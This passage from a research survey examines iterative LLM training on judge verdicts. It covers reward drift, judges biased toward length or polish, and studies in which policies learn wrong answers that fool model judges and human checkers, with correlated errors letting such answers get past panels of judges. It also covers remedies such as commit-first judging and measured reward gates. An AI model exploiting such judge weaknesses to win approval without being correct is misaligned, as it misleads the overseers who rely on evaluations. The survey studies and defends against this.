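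When the researchers extended the training to five rounds, SPIN and iterative DPO never beat their first-round scores. DRIFT reached 52.5 in round four and fell to 51.2 in round five. On UltraFeedback, however, DRIFT's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 39.7% before training to 37.1% after round two.

### Two failures with closer measurements

Judges often favour long answers, but a preference for short ones can cause just as much trouble. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) describes an attempt to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's Chinese prose less formulaic. A language-model judge compared pairs of short essays, and Qian trained the model on the pairs where the judge chose the same winner regardless of which essay came first. The shorter essay won in 68% of those pairs.

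The prompts asked for about 300 characters. All five training attempts started from the same base policy and reused judgments of its answers, so they are alternative versions of one round.

| Attempt | Training pairs | Method | Median length (characters) | Win rate against the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | – | 237 | – |
| 1 | 89 | DPO | 151 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 240 | DPO | 75 | not tested |
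| 3 | 90 | DPO, with lengths in each pair at most 30 characters apart | 121 | not tested |
| 4 | 240 | DPO plus anchor, weight 0.3 | 173 | not tested |
| 5 | 240 | DPO plus anchor, weight 0.1 | 156 | 77.1% |

The anchor is an extra term that raises the probability of the winning essay itself, in addition to its advantage over the losing one. A weight of 0.3 restored some of the length but removed the improvement in style. A weight of 0.1 kept that improvement and nearly eliminated repetition. The study's text gives longer median lengths for attempts 3 to 5 than its table does, but the order is the same.

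In a direct comparison, attempt 5 was no better than attempt 1. The win rates also come from only 24 comparisons, judged by the same model that labelled the training pairs. Length is a more trustworthy measure here because the prompt specifies it, and Qian found the failure in attempt 2 by checking length before any comparison of quality.

In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) followed a 30-billion-parameter multilingual model through three rounds of training, each with a different training signal. The first used mostly automatic checks. The second used a 26-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of answers. The third had no reward and trained the model to imitate the next-token probabilities of its round-one version.

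In one test, the model had to find a short answer in a passage written in an Indian language. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap with a reference phrase, fell from 50.4 after round one to 17.7 after 20 steps of training with the judge, then recovered to 47.1 after 20 steps of imitation. During the judge round, the model's score for following instructions about a supplied passage rose from 60.0% to 64.0%, but its score on a test of precise instructions in English fell from 50.3% to 45.3%.

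The judge had done well on standard tests, including one designed to catch judges that reward style. Answers became much longer even though the training reward gave a bonus to the shortest good answer. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judge may prefer full explanations to short quotations, but they did not measure this.

Extra words alone cannot explain the loss. The exact-match test used after the judge round accepted answers of any length containing the reference phrase, but the model passed only 1.9% of the time. It may have given wrong answers, paraphrased the phrase or answered in another language. A related model, trained in its first round without the Indian-language tasks and language reward, had a similar problem before any judge round. Its F1 score fell from 36.5 to 17.2 while the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

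### The runs compared

| Run | Source of verdicts | Rounds | Separate measure of quality | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself | 2, after supervised training | Blind human comparisons | Round 2 (M3) |
| Liu and colleagues, no length term | Fixed reward model | 3 | Arena-Hard | The policy trained only on round-one data |
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | The same model | 5 edits, no training | Human scores | Before the last edit |
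| SCOPE | Frozen original model | 3 | Eight benchmarks, scored by another model | Round 3 |
| SCOPE, no length penalty | Frozen original model | 3 | The same benchmarks | Round 2 |
| DICE | The policy's change in the previous round | 3 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Round 2 |
| DRIFT, user data | Dissatisfied users | 5 | WildBench | Round 4 |
| SPIN, in the DRIFT study | Replies that satisfied users | 5 | WildBench | Before training |
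| Qian | Language-model judge | 1, in five versions | Requested length | Before training |
| Raj and colleagues | Trained judge in round 2 only | 3 | Overlap with reference answers | Round 1 |

Humans judged quality in only two of these runs. Several others used another language model as the evaluator, which may share the training judge's preferences. Where the last round gave the best result, the peak is unknown because quality might have kept rising with more rounds.

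### Which declines are reward drift?

To attribute a decline to reward drift, we need evidence that the reward accepted or favoured the worse answers. An experiment can test this by comparing the judge's scores with a trusted measure, or by changing only the reward and seeing whether the decline disappears.

The essay-editing study has the most direct comparison, since the judge and the human annotators scored the same drafts and disagreed about the final edit. Forgetting and weak training signals cannot explain the result because the weights never changed. But for the same reason, the study cannot show how much a judge's errors accumulate through training.

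SCOPE tested the effect of removing the length penalty from the reward. With the same starting model and number of rounds, the round-three score fell from 43.1 to 32.8. The judge tended to score longer answers higher, and the Solver eventually cut its private reasoning, which left more room for the visible answer, before training collapsed. Drift toward longer answers started this failure, although unstable training probably also contributed to the final drop.

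The version without task checks shows that a model that writes tasks can drift too. The Challenger began writing generic tasks that had little to do with the source article. The Solver still met a moderate share of the requirements, so the Challenger kept earning its reward while the tasks taught the Solver less.

Qian's short essays clearly departed from what the prompt requested, but the judge may not be fully responsible. The two essays in a training pair differed by at most 100 characters, and the judge had never compared a 75-character essay with one of normal length. If the judge would have rejected the very short essay, DPO extended a mild preference well beyond the evidence, and a second round with new verdicts could have corrected the problem. If the judge would have preferred the short essay, another round would have made the problem worse.

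The same kind of test would help explain Raj and colleagues' results. The judge could compare the answers the model gave on the same passages before and after the judge round. If it preferred the later answers, that would show that the reward favoured the failure. If it preferred the earlier ones, that would suggest that habits learned on other prompts had spread to this task.

SPIN has no judge, so a judge's preferences cannot explain its decline. Instead, it follows a fixed rule that always prefers the reference answer to the policy's own, and this rule can be wrong. If the policy already writes better answers than those in the reference data, every pair trains it to imitate something worse. This would be reward drift caused by a fixed rule rather than a judge, and it would explain why SPIN got worse from the first round. The DRIFT study did not check how often the policy's answers were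 better.

DICE's third-round drop is harder to classify. In the exact solution for training with a KL penalty, a fully trained round changes the log-probabilities in proportion to the reward. DICE uses that change as the next reward. Apart from the length correction and the original data it mixes in, an idealised version would therefore apply the same reward in every round, each time with an updated reference model. That is likely to cause over-optimisation, but the policy that used a scoring guide also declined, and its judge worked differently. The two methods may have failed for a shared reason, such as their prompts or the lack of variety in their answers.

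### Rival explanations for a late decline

One possible reason is that the two answers in a pair become too similar. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts and had GPT-4o mini score the winning and losing answers. The gap between them shrank ninefold over the rounds. The researchers also proved a bound on the part of the DPO update that separates the two answers:

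$$\|g^{+} - g^{-}\| \le C\,\|h^{+} - h^{-}\|$$

Here $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ are gradients, the changes to the weights that most quickly make the winning and the losing answer more likely. The model's internal representations of the two answers are $h^{+}$ and $h^{-}$. As these representations converge, the update shrinks toward zero, as long as $C$, which depends on the pair, stays bounded.

A vanishing update explains why training stops helping, but for quality to fall, the remaining updates must point the wrong way. Suppose the judge's comparison of two answers has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The next table shows how often the judge picks the better answer as the true gap in quality shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1.

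| True gap in quality | Unbiased judge | Judge that adds 0.3 to the worse answer for its polish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 96% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 34% |

The judge's bias hardly matters while the answers differ a lot, but it determines most verdicts once they are similar. DPO gives each verdict equal weight, however narrow the win. Shrinking contrast between answers can therefore turn a tolerable bias into reward drift, so the two explanations can both apply.

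To maintain the contrast between winning and losing answers, the temporal method takes losing answers from the original model when they score lower than the current model's worst answer. It also trains a temporary next version of the policy and uses its answers as winners when they score higher. The method reached a 29.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training with similar computation. However, it also draws on answers from up to three models for each prompt, so the result does not isolate the effect of contrast. DRIFT also keeps its losing answers fixed, which may help explain why it improved for longer.

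Chen and colleagues suggest that DICE declined because it used the same prompts in every round. They suspect that new prompts would have reduced the drop, but they did not test this. DRIFT also reused its prompts and still improved until round four, so repetition does not always cause a decline by round three. In SCOPE, a frozen Challenger kept writing new tasks, but the Solver outgrew them, meeting 71% of the requirements by the last round. Its benchmark scores nearly levelled off but did not fall. Tasks that a model can no longer learn from may therefore be more likely to cause a plateau than a decline.

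Loss of diversity could have caused several of these problems by giving the judge fewer distinct answers to choose from. Wang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from each method for 50 prompts and mapped them by meaning. DRIFT's answers covered more of the high-reward regions than those from SPIN or iterative DPO. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that diversity fell first, since a biased judge can also reduce diversity by rewarding one style.

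Overtraining on the same data can also do harm. In the DICE study, continuing to train Zephyr-7B on a fixed preference dataset lowered its length-controlled win rate from 13.4% to 5.0% between the first and second rounds, while Llama-3-8B's win rate rose slightly with the same training. Neither model produced or judged new training answers in that test, so shrinking contrast or a drifting judge could not have caused Zephyr's decline.

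### An experiment that would separate the causes

A follow-up to DICE could start from the round-two policy, which had the best results, and run several versions of round three. Each version would change one thing and use the same number of pairs and training steps.

| Change to round three | Likely cause if the decline disappears |
|---|---|
| Trusted labellers judge the same pairs | Wrong verdicts |
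| New prompts, same judge | Repeated prompts |
| Losing answers from an earlier policy, same judge | Shrinking contrast |
| Candidates from several earlier policies, same judge | Loss of diversity |

Trusted labels would help whether the judge's errors were random or biased. To find out which they were, the researchers could look for a feature shared by the answers the judge wrongly preferred, such as length or a confident tone. They should also check for the mark of reward drift, which is that the original judge rates the round-three answers at least as highly as the round-two answers while the labellers rate them lower.

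Training DICE on random verdicts would show how much harm comes from the training itself. In Fu and Xue's experiment, three rounds of training with half the verdicts reversed left the policy about as good as it was at the start. If random verdicts did as little harm to DICE, a drop of about seven points would require a more consistent push in the wrong direction.

The average quality of a policy's answers doesn't show whether it can still write good ones, so diversity needs a separate measurement. Trusted labellers could pick the best of 16 answers from each round's policy. If the average falls across rounds but the best answer stays as good, the policy can still write well and the judge is reinforcing the wrong answers. If the best answer also gets worse, the policy has lost some of the good answers that a better judge would need to reinforce.

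These comparisons require more human judgments than most studies collect. By a standard calculation, a study needs about 200 blind comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one policy's answers 60% of the time. Qian gives a more cautious estimate of 300. The human evaluation of M1, M2 and M3 used 50 prompts, which was enough to detect a large improvement, but it could easily have missed a modest decline.

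## How far can a judge's score part from the truth where answers can be checked?

When quality declines during open-ended training, the cause is hard to identify because the evidence about quality usually comes from another judge. On a task with an answer key, researchers can hide the key from the judge and the policy, train on the judge's verdicts alone, and then use the key to count the judge's mistakes. The judge receives only a question and a candidate answer, as it would in an open-ended task.

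*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied this design to human judges. It used RLHF to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and the other to write programs. People then had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that judges accepted) rose by 24 points for one version of the reading task and by 18 points for programming.

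### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the model itself as the judge instead of people. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the judge scored them from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the policy with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. To keep accuracy low and leave room for errors, Zhou turned off the model's extended reasoning and required a short, structured reply.

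On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three seeds, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. When Zhou extended training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

The gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on three numbers. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge accepts a share $a(1-m)$ of all answers correctly and a share $(1-a)f$ wrongly, so

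$$\text{gap} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

The error rates from one of the three seeds give:

| | Accuracy $a$ | False positives $f$ | False negatives $m$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.209 | 0.651 | 0.036 | 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507 |
| After training | 0.202 | 0.906 | 0.035 | 0.723 − 0.007 = 0.716 |

The average final gap over the three seeds was slightly larger, at 0.735. About two thirds of it existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Training added the rest, almost entirely by making wrong answers more acceptable to the judge.

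A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap can't exceed $1-a$. This limit holds for any judge, but the distance from it varies between settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
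| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

The gap is much smaller when the policy is usually right, because the judge has fewer wrong answers to accept. But that doesn't make the judge reliable, since it still accepted more than half of the wrong answers with reasoning allowed.

### What caused the rise?

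The policy and judge shared weights, so the judge could have become more lenient as the policy trained. To test this, Zhou froze the original judge and used it to evaluate answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average after training, so longer answers do not explain the rise.

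As a control, Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match to the correct answer and left the rest of the training unchanged. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. Training on the judge's verdicts had raised the pass rate by 14 points with no gain in accuracy, so DPO alone did not cause the gap to widen. However, the small gain from perfect verdicts also shows that the policy had little room to improve in this setting under any judge.

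### Do other judges catch the errors?

Zhou gave the same answers to judges that were not used in training. The last column of the table shows the pass rate each judge would have reported, calculated from its error rates and the policy's accuracy.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | All answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 72% → 92% |
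| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 65% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 54% → 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 81% → 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% → 55% | 50% → 57% |

Every judge's scores would have shown an improvement, although accuracy had not risen. The policy had therefore learned more than a quirk of its own judge. The effect was weakest with Llama, which also rejected more correct answers after training.

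Requiring several judges to agree helps less than we might expect, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 80% of those and 20% of the others. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If the judges' errors were unrelated, 12.5% of wrong answers would get past all three, but in this example 26% do. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, 51% do.

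Zhou also trained a policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. Zhou proves that any rule for combining votes has this weakness if it never penalises an extra vote in favour, assuming that a single shared impression of plausibility drives all the judges' verdicts. The proof would not cover a judge that checks something else, such as the arithmetic.

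Judges share mistakes even on answers that no policy has optimised. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated judges. A correlation of 0.21 reduced the ten judges to about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their error correlation was 0.56, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of one leading and one open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, so differences in ability may diversify a panel more than differences in maker do.

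### Tests with fewer restrictions

The main objection to the headline result is that Zhou created the low accuracy by suppressing reasoning. A programming test avoids this problem by letting the model reason normally. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems and then judged them. With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the hidden unit-test pass rate was 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

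Some of that increase is automatic, since a judge is more likely to find a program it accepts among 16 than when it sees only one. But the gain in correctness was tiny, whereas a judge with the error rates Zhou measured should have raised the share of correct programs to about 40% if every problem had been equally hard. This judge was probably better at recognising easy problems than at picking the best program for a given problem.

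The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt. On the same 1,920 programs, Llama's pass rate after selection was 11 points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72 points above it with a lenient one.

Results also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the GSM8K training with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge:

| Seed | Judge's pass rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
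| 0 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% |
| 1 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% |
| 2 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% |
| 3 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% |
| 4 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% |

Three of the five runs inflated the pass rate and also made the answers longer. A team that ran only seed 2 or 4 could have concluded that the judge was safe.

A self-judged reward can also produce real gains before it fails. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with reasoning allowed. The reward was the log-probability that the model, acting as judge, answered yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly matching training on exact answers. When they continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was correct. Averaging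 the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse.

The flat accuracy in Zhou's main experiment therefore does not generalize to all self-judged training. Rentschler and Roberts's initial model could reach many more correct answers by reasoning once training encouraged it, whereas Zhou's answer format prevented this. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a similar late collapse when a model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The model learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

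### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring. With the candidate answer in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then tested commit-first judging, which requires the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison and to accept the candidate only if the two match. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though the candidate was still visible.

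The reason is simple if the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate. The judge can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

$$f \le 1-s,$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on those problems. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, which limits its false-positive rate to 7%. A rate of 71.9% is far above that, so the judge that was merely told to solve the problem first must have let the candidate influence its verdict.

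The same inequality explains why a weak judge may gain nothing from committing first. If a judge solves only 20% of the problems, the limit is 80%, which offers little protection if the judge and policy tend to make the same mistakes. It would also reject most correct answers, because they would not match its own. In the programming test, committing first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

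Zhou's setting may make the remedy look stronger than it would be elsewhere. The same 4-billion-parameter model was 21% accurate as a policy and 93% accurate when it solved the problems as a judge, largely because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. If a policy fails because the task is hard, a judge of equal ability will often fail too. Extra reasoning may also account for part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate could write 2,048.

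The inflation did not occur when the policy was trained on verdicts from a judge that had solved the problems without seeing the candidate answers. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested what happens when the judge's own answer is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in 12 batches of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs from each batch guided the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the four tasks were too easy to reveal a difference. For the other two tasks, the table shows how many of the 96 programs in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests.

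| Task | Ordinary judge | Commit-first judge | Judge's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | Correct |
| Reading written durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | Wrong |

On the intervals task, the ordinary judge noticed the faulty line, described its effect accurately and praised it. On the durations task, one commit-first run ended with programs that scored exactly the same on the hidden tests as the judge's own faulty solution.

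Gozel suggests a check that takes little effort: have the judge solve some of the tasks and mark its answers against hidden tests. Opus solved the intervals task in only one of three attempts, so its correct committed solution may have been partly luck, and another run could have gone badly. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the task every time, and when it was the ordinary judge for that task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. Neither model solved the durations task.

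Gozel also examined 24 default judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. Committing first would make sense for all 24, but none of them used it. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but the configurations are public, so anyone can check them.

### A failure without a rising reward

In these experiments, wrong answers usually came with high or rising scores. The Spider run in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* that ended at 0.0% accuracy was an exception. Its reward was the log-probability that DeepSeek V4 Flash gave to a database query being fully correct, and the average reward fell from −1.10 to −1.41 during the run. Two other runs with the same judge but different seeds raised accuracy from 47.9% before training to 61.5% and 60.3%.

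In the failed run, the model learned to surround each query with explanatory prose. On the held-out questions, 1,030 of 1,034 answers had this format, which the evaluator rejects without checking the query itself. The score of zero therefore doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to write queries. The extra prose may be harmless when a person reads the answer, but it makes the answer fail when another program has to execute it.

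The judge allowed the change because its instructions were to assess correctness and disregard style, so it had little reason to reject a correct query wrapped in an explanation. It may have scored the new format the same as the old one, or slightly higher. A falling average reward can't settle this, because GRPO compares only answers to the same question. Comparing the rewards for wrapped and bare queries within the same group would show which it was.

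A lack of contrast between rewards is not an established cause of this failure. The paper reports that 87% to 98% of groups had identical rewards, but that was in a different run, where an answer key provided the reward for multiple-choice questions and the model's answers shrank to four tokens.

The format of answers can also drift while the reward rises. In another experiment from the same paper, the reward for GSM8K answers was how often GPT-5 Mini labeled them as something it could have written. That rate rose from 85% to 88%, but accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1% as the policy began writing its final answers in a mathematical notation that the evaluator could not read.

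### What carries over to essays and designs?

The size of Zhou's gap does not carry over to open-ended writing, because it depends on a low accuracy that Zhou created on purpose. An essay may not even have a single accuracy from which to calculate a gap. But the process that widened the gap does not require an answer key. If a judge can mistake a convincing answer for a good one, training can make bad answers more convincing.

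Without an answer key, researchers often check the training judge against another judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different model family, while acknowledging that this judge "is not ground truth". It measures how far the two judges' scores diverge during training, and argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide such a divergence. But errors that both judges share can grow without making their scores diverge. If Gemma had audited Zhou's training run, the share of answers it accepted would have risen from 81% to 93%, and its difference from the training judge would have shrunk from nine points to one. So agreement between judges is weak evidence that quality has improved, though divergence is still a useful warning.

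Commit-first judging is harder to transfer to open-ended writing, because a good essay would not match the one the judge wrote first. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, show how a reference can mislead when many answers are acceptable. They asked a judge to find errors in news summaries. With the source article alone, it wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences. When they added a human-written summary as a reference, it wrongly flagged 70%, probably because it treated details missing from that summary as errors. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect answers) from 0.65 with no supporting material to 0.92.

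An essay written by the judge itself would be the less helpful kind of reference, and its quality would depend on how well the judge writes. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that using a model's own answers as references strengthened the link between how well it does a task and how well it judges that task. This is an advantage when the model is capable, but it makes a poor model's judgements depend more on its weaknesses.

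Committing to criteria may work better than committing to an answer. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline in which the judge reads only the prompt, writes four to seven specific questions about what a good response needs, and then sees the candidates. A persuasive candidate therefore can't influence the choice of criteria, but the judge may still wrongly conclude that the candidate meets them, or may choose poor criteria.

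Many open-ended tasks also contain parts with definite answers. An essay about a supplied document makes factual claims that researchers can check against a hidden list. Before seeing any bridge designs, a judge can work out the load the bridge must carry. Neither check would show whether the essay is well argued or whether the bridge suits its surroundings.

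## Can a quantitative reward keep later rounds on course?

A measured signal can stop a policy from following a judge's errors, but only if it measures something the judge gets wrong and it still separates the policy's better answers from its worse ones. Designers can add such a signal in at least six ways, which differ in what happens when the judge and the measurement disagree.

The table applies each method to the substance-and-polish example. The judge still scores answers by $0.2s + 0.8p$, true quality is still $s - 0.25p$, and $s + p$ is at most 6. The policy starts at (3,2), with a true quality of 2.5. The only addition is a program that measures substance, $s$.

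| Method | Setting | Favoured answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | – | (0,6) | −1.5 |
| Weighted sum | Weight of 0.5 on $s$ | (0,6) | −1.5 |
| Weighted sum | Weight of 1 on $s$ | (6,0) | 6 |
| Weighted sum | Weight of 1, but the program stops counting at $s = 3$ | (3,3) | 2.25 |
| Pass-or-fail gate | $s$ must be at least 3 | (3,3) | 2.25 |
| Constraint | Average $s$ must be at least 3 | Any mix that averages (3,3) | 2.25 on average |
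| Filter on pairs | Keep a pair only if judge and program pick the same winner | Between (3,3) and about (4.3,1.7) | 2.25 to 3.9 |
| Schedule | Program first, then the judge for two units of movement | (4,2) | 3.5 |
| Retrained judge | One measured comparison | (6,0) | 6 |

### Adding the measurement to the score

The simplest method is a weighted sum. If $q(x,y)$ is the judge's score and $m(x,y)$ the measurement, the policy trains on

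$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w\,m(x,y).$$

In the example, the reward becomes $(0.2 + w)s + 0.8p$, so replacing one unit of polish with one of substance changes the reward by $w - 0.6$. If $w$ is below 0.6, the best answer is still (0,6), as it was without the measurement. If $w$ is above 0.6, the best answer is (6,0). Designers who don't know how much the judge overrates polish can't work out this threshold in advance.

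Suppose $w = 1$ and the program counts substance only up to $s = 3$. Exchanging polish for substance then adds 0.4 to the reward below that limit and subtracts 0.6 above it, so the answer with the highest reward is (3,3). The measurement prevents the collapse to −1.5, but true quality is still lower than before training. Increasing $w$ would not change that, because the program doesn't count substance above the limit.

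A real training run shows a similar pattern. SCOPE's reward includes a small bonus that grows with the number of valid searches, up to three per answer. Kwan and colleagues found that all three of their models converged on about three searches per answer by the last round. The limit on the bonus may not be the only reason, since a fourth search may not have been useful.

Pass-or-fail measurements lose influence as the policy improves. GRPO and DPO learn only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a test that every answer passes contributes nothing. If each answer has a 50% chance of passing, all answers in a group of four get the same result 12.5% of the time. At a 95% pass rate, this happens 81% of the time, and the judge's scores alone determine what the policy learns from those groups. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so in those groups, judge scores of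 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 push the policy as hard as scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0.

Some designers apply the weighted sum to a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) argues that factual correctness should carry more weight than style. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks each criterion as checkable or fuzzy. Code tests the checkable criteria, such as whether an answer gives a particular time, and a judge assesses the fuzzy ones. If the checkable criteria carry only a tenth of the total weight, the judge still controls most of the reward.

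Adding measurements can make a reward agree better with people before any training. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system for generating educational web pages, compared its reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The judges' scores alone correlated with the ratings at 0.715, and adding the other terms in the reward raised the correlation. The test used a fixed set of pages, so it doesn't show whether the agreement would last through training.

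The reward also has to measure the ability that might degrade. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a judge to choose the winners and gives the shortest winner the largest reward, which counters a preference for length. Raj and colleagues also combined a judge with length terms in their second round, yet the model's ability to extract short answers from a passage collapsed. Their reward measured an answer's length but not whether it contained the right phrase.

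### Gates and constraints

A gate lets the judge score only those answers that pass a test:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} q(x,y) & \text{if } m(x,y) \ge \tau \\ r_{\text{fail}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the pass mark, and $r_{\text{fail}}$ is lower than any score a passing answer can get. Among passing answers, the reward depends only on the judge's preferences, so training doesn't push the policy above the pass mark. In the example, it settles at $(\tau,\, 6-\tau)$, with a true quality of $1.25\tau - 1.5$. The pass mark must be above 3.2 for training to improve on the starting answer. But none of the round-one answers has more than three units of substance, so all of them would fail and the policy would learn nothing. The designers would have to start with a lower mark and raise it as the policy improves.

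Gates can also decide whether to accept a whole update. *SkillCoach* (2026) revises the rubric that it uses to evaluate how AI agents apply skills. It accepts a revision only if

$$H_{\text{new}} \ge H_{\text{old}} \quad\text{and}\quad Q_{\text{new}} \ge Q_{\text{old}} + \delta,$$

where $H$ is a score from the benchmark's own test results, $Q$ is a softer measure of quality, and $\delta$ is the smallest improvement that counts. The judge models cannot alter $H$.

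Such a gate prevents a measured decline, but it relies on $Q$ to detect an improvement. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites its own instructions for making explainer videos. In the first round, a judge preferred the rewritten version by 11 votes to 1. Further comparisons showed that the judge favoured whichever video came second, and they gave no statistical support for the rewrite. After correcting for order, the researchers ran another round. The vote on held-out topics was 2–2 and one topic's rubric score fell, so they rejected the update. They kept fixed rules and rendering checks as the gate and used the judge only for matters of taste.

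A gate that relies entirely on measurements can still accept a series of harmful updates, as the time-limit example from Moser and colleagues showed. They recommend keeping the fast test for each round and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

A constraint sets a minimum for the average measurement instead of for each answer. The policy maximises $\mathbb{E}[q]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[m] \ge \tau$, and training adjusts the weight on the measurement automatically:

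1. Train the policy on $q + \lambda m$, starting from some weight $\lambda \ge 0$.
2. Measure the average of $m$ over the new policy's answers, $\bar m$.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta(\tau - \bar m)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and repeat.

The weight rises while the policy falls short of the minimum and drops when the policy exceeds it, so the designers don't need to know the judge's bias. In the example, the weight settles at 0.6, where every answer with $s + p = 6$ earns the same reward. The policy could meet an average of 3 by always writing (3,3), or by writing (6,0) half the time and (0,6) the other half. Average true quality is 2.25 in both cases, but in the second, half the users get an answer that is all polish.

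*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts this procedure to DPO, adds a bonus for exploring answers that the preference data does not cover, and proves guarantees for the resulting policy. However, it learns the constrained quantity from preference data too, so its constraint, unlike a measured one, can inherit a judge's errors.

### Filtering the preference pairs

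In DPO, the measurement can decide which pairs the policy trains on. The strictest filter keeps a pair only if the judge and the measurement choose the same winner:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{keep}} = \{(y^{+}, y^{-}) : q(y^{+}) > q(y^{-}) \ \text{and}\ m(y^{+}) > m(y^{-})\}.$$

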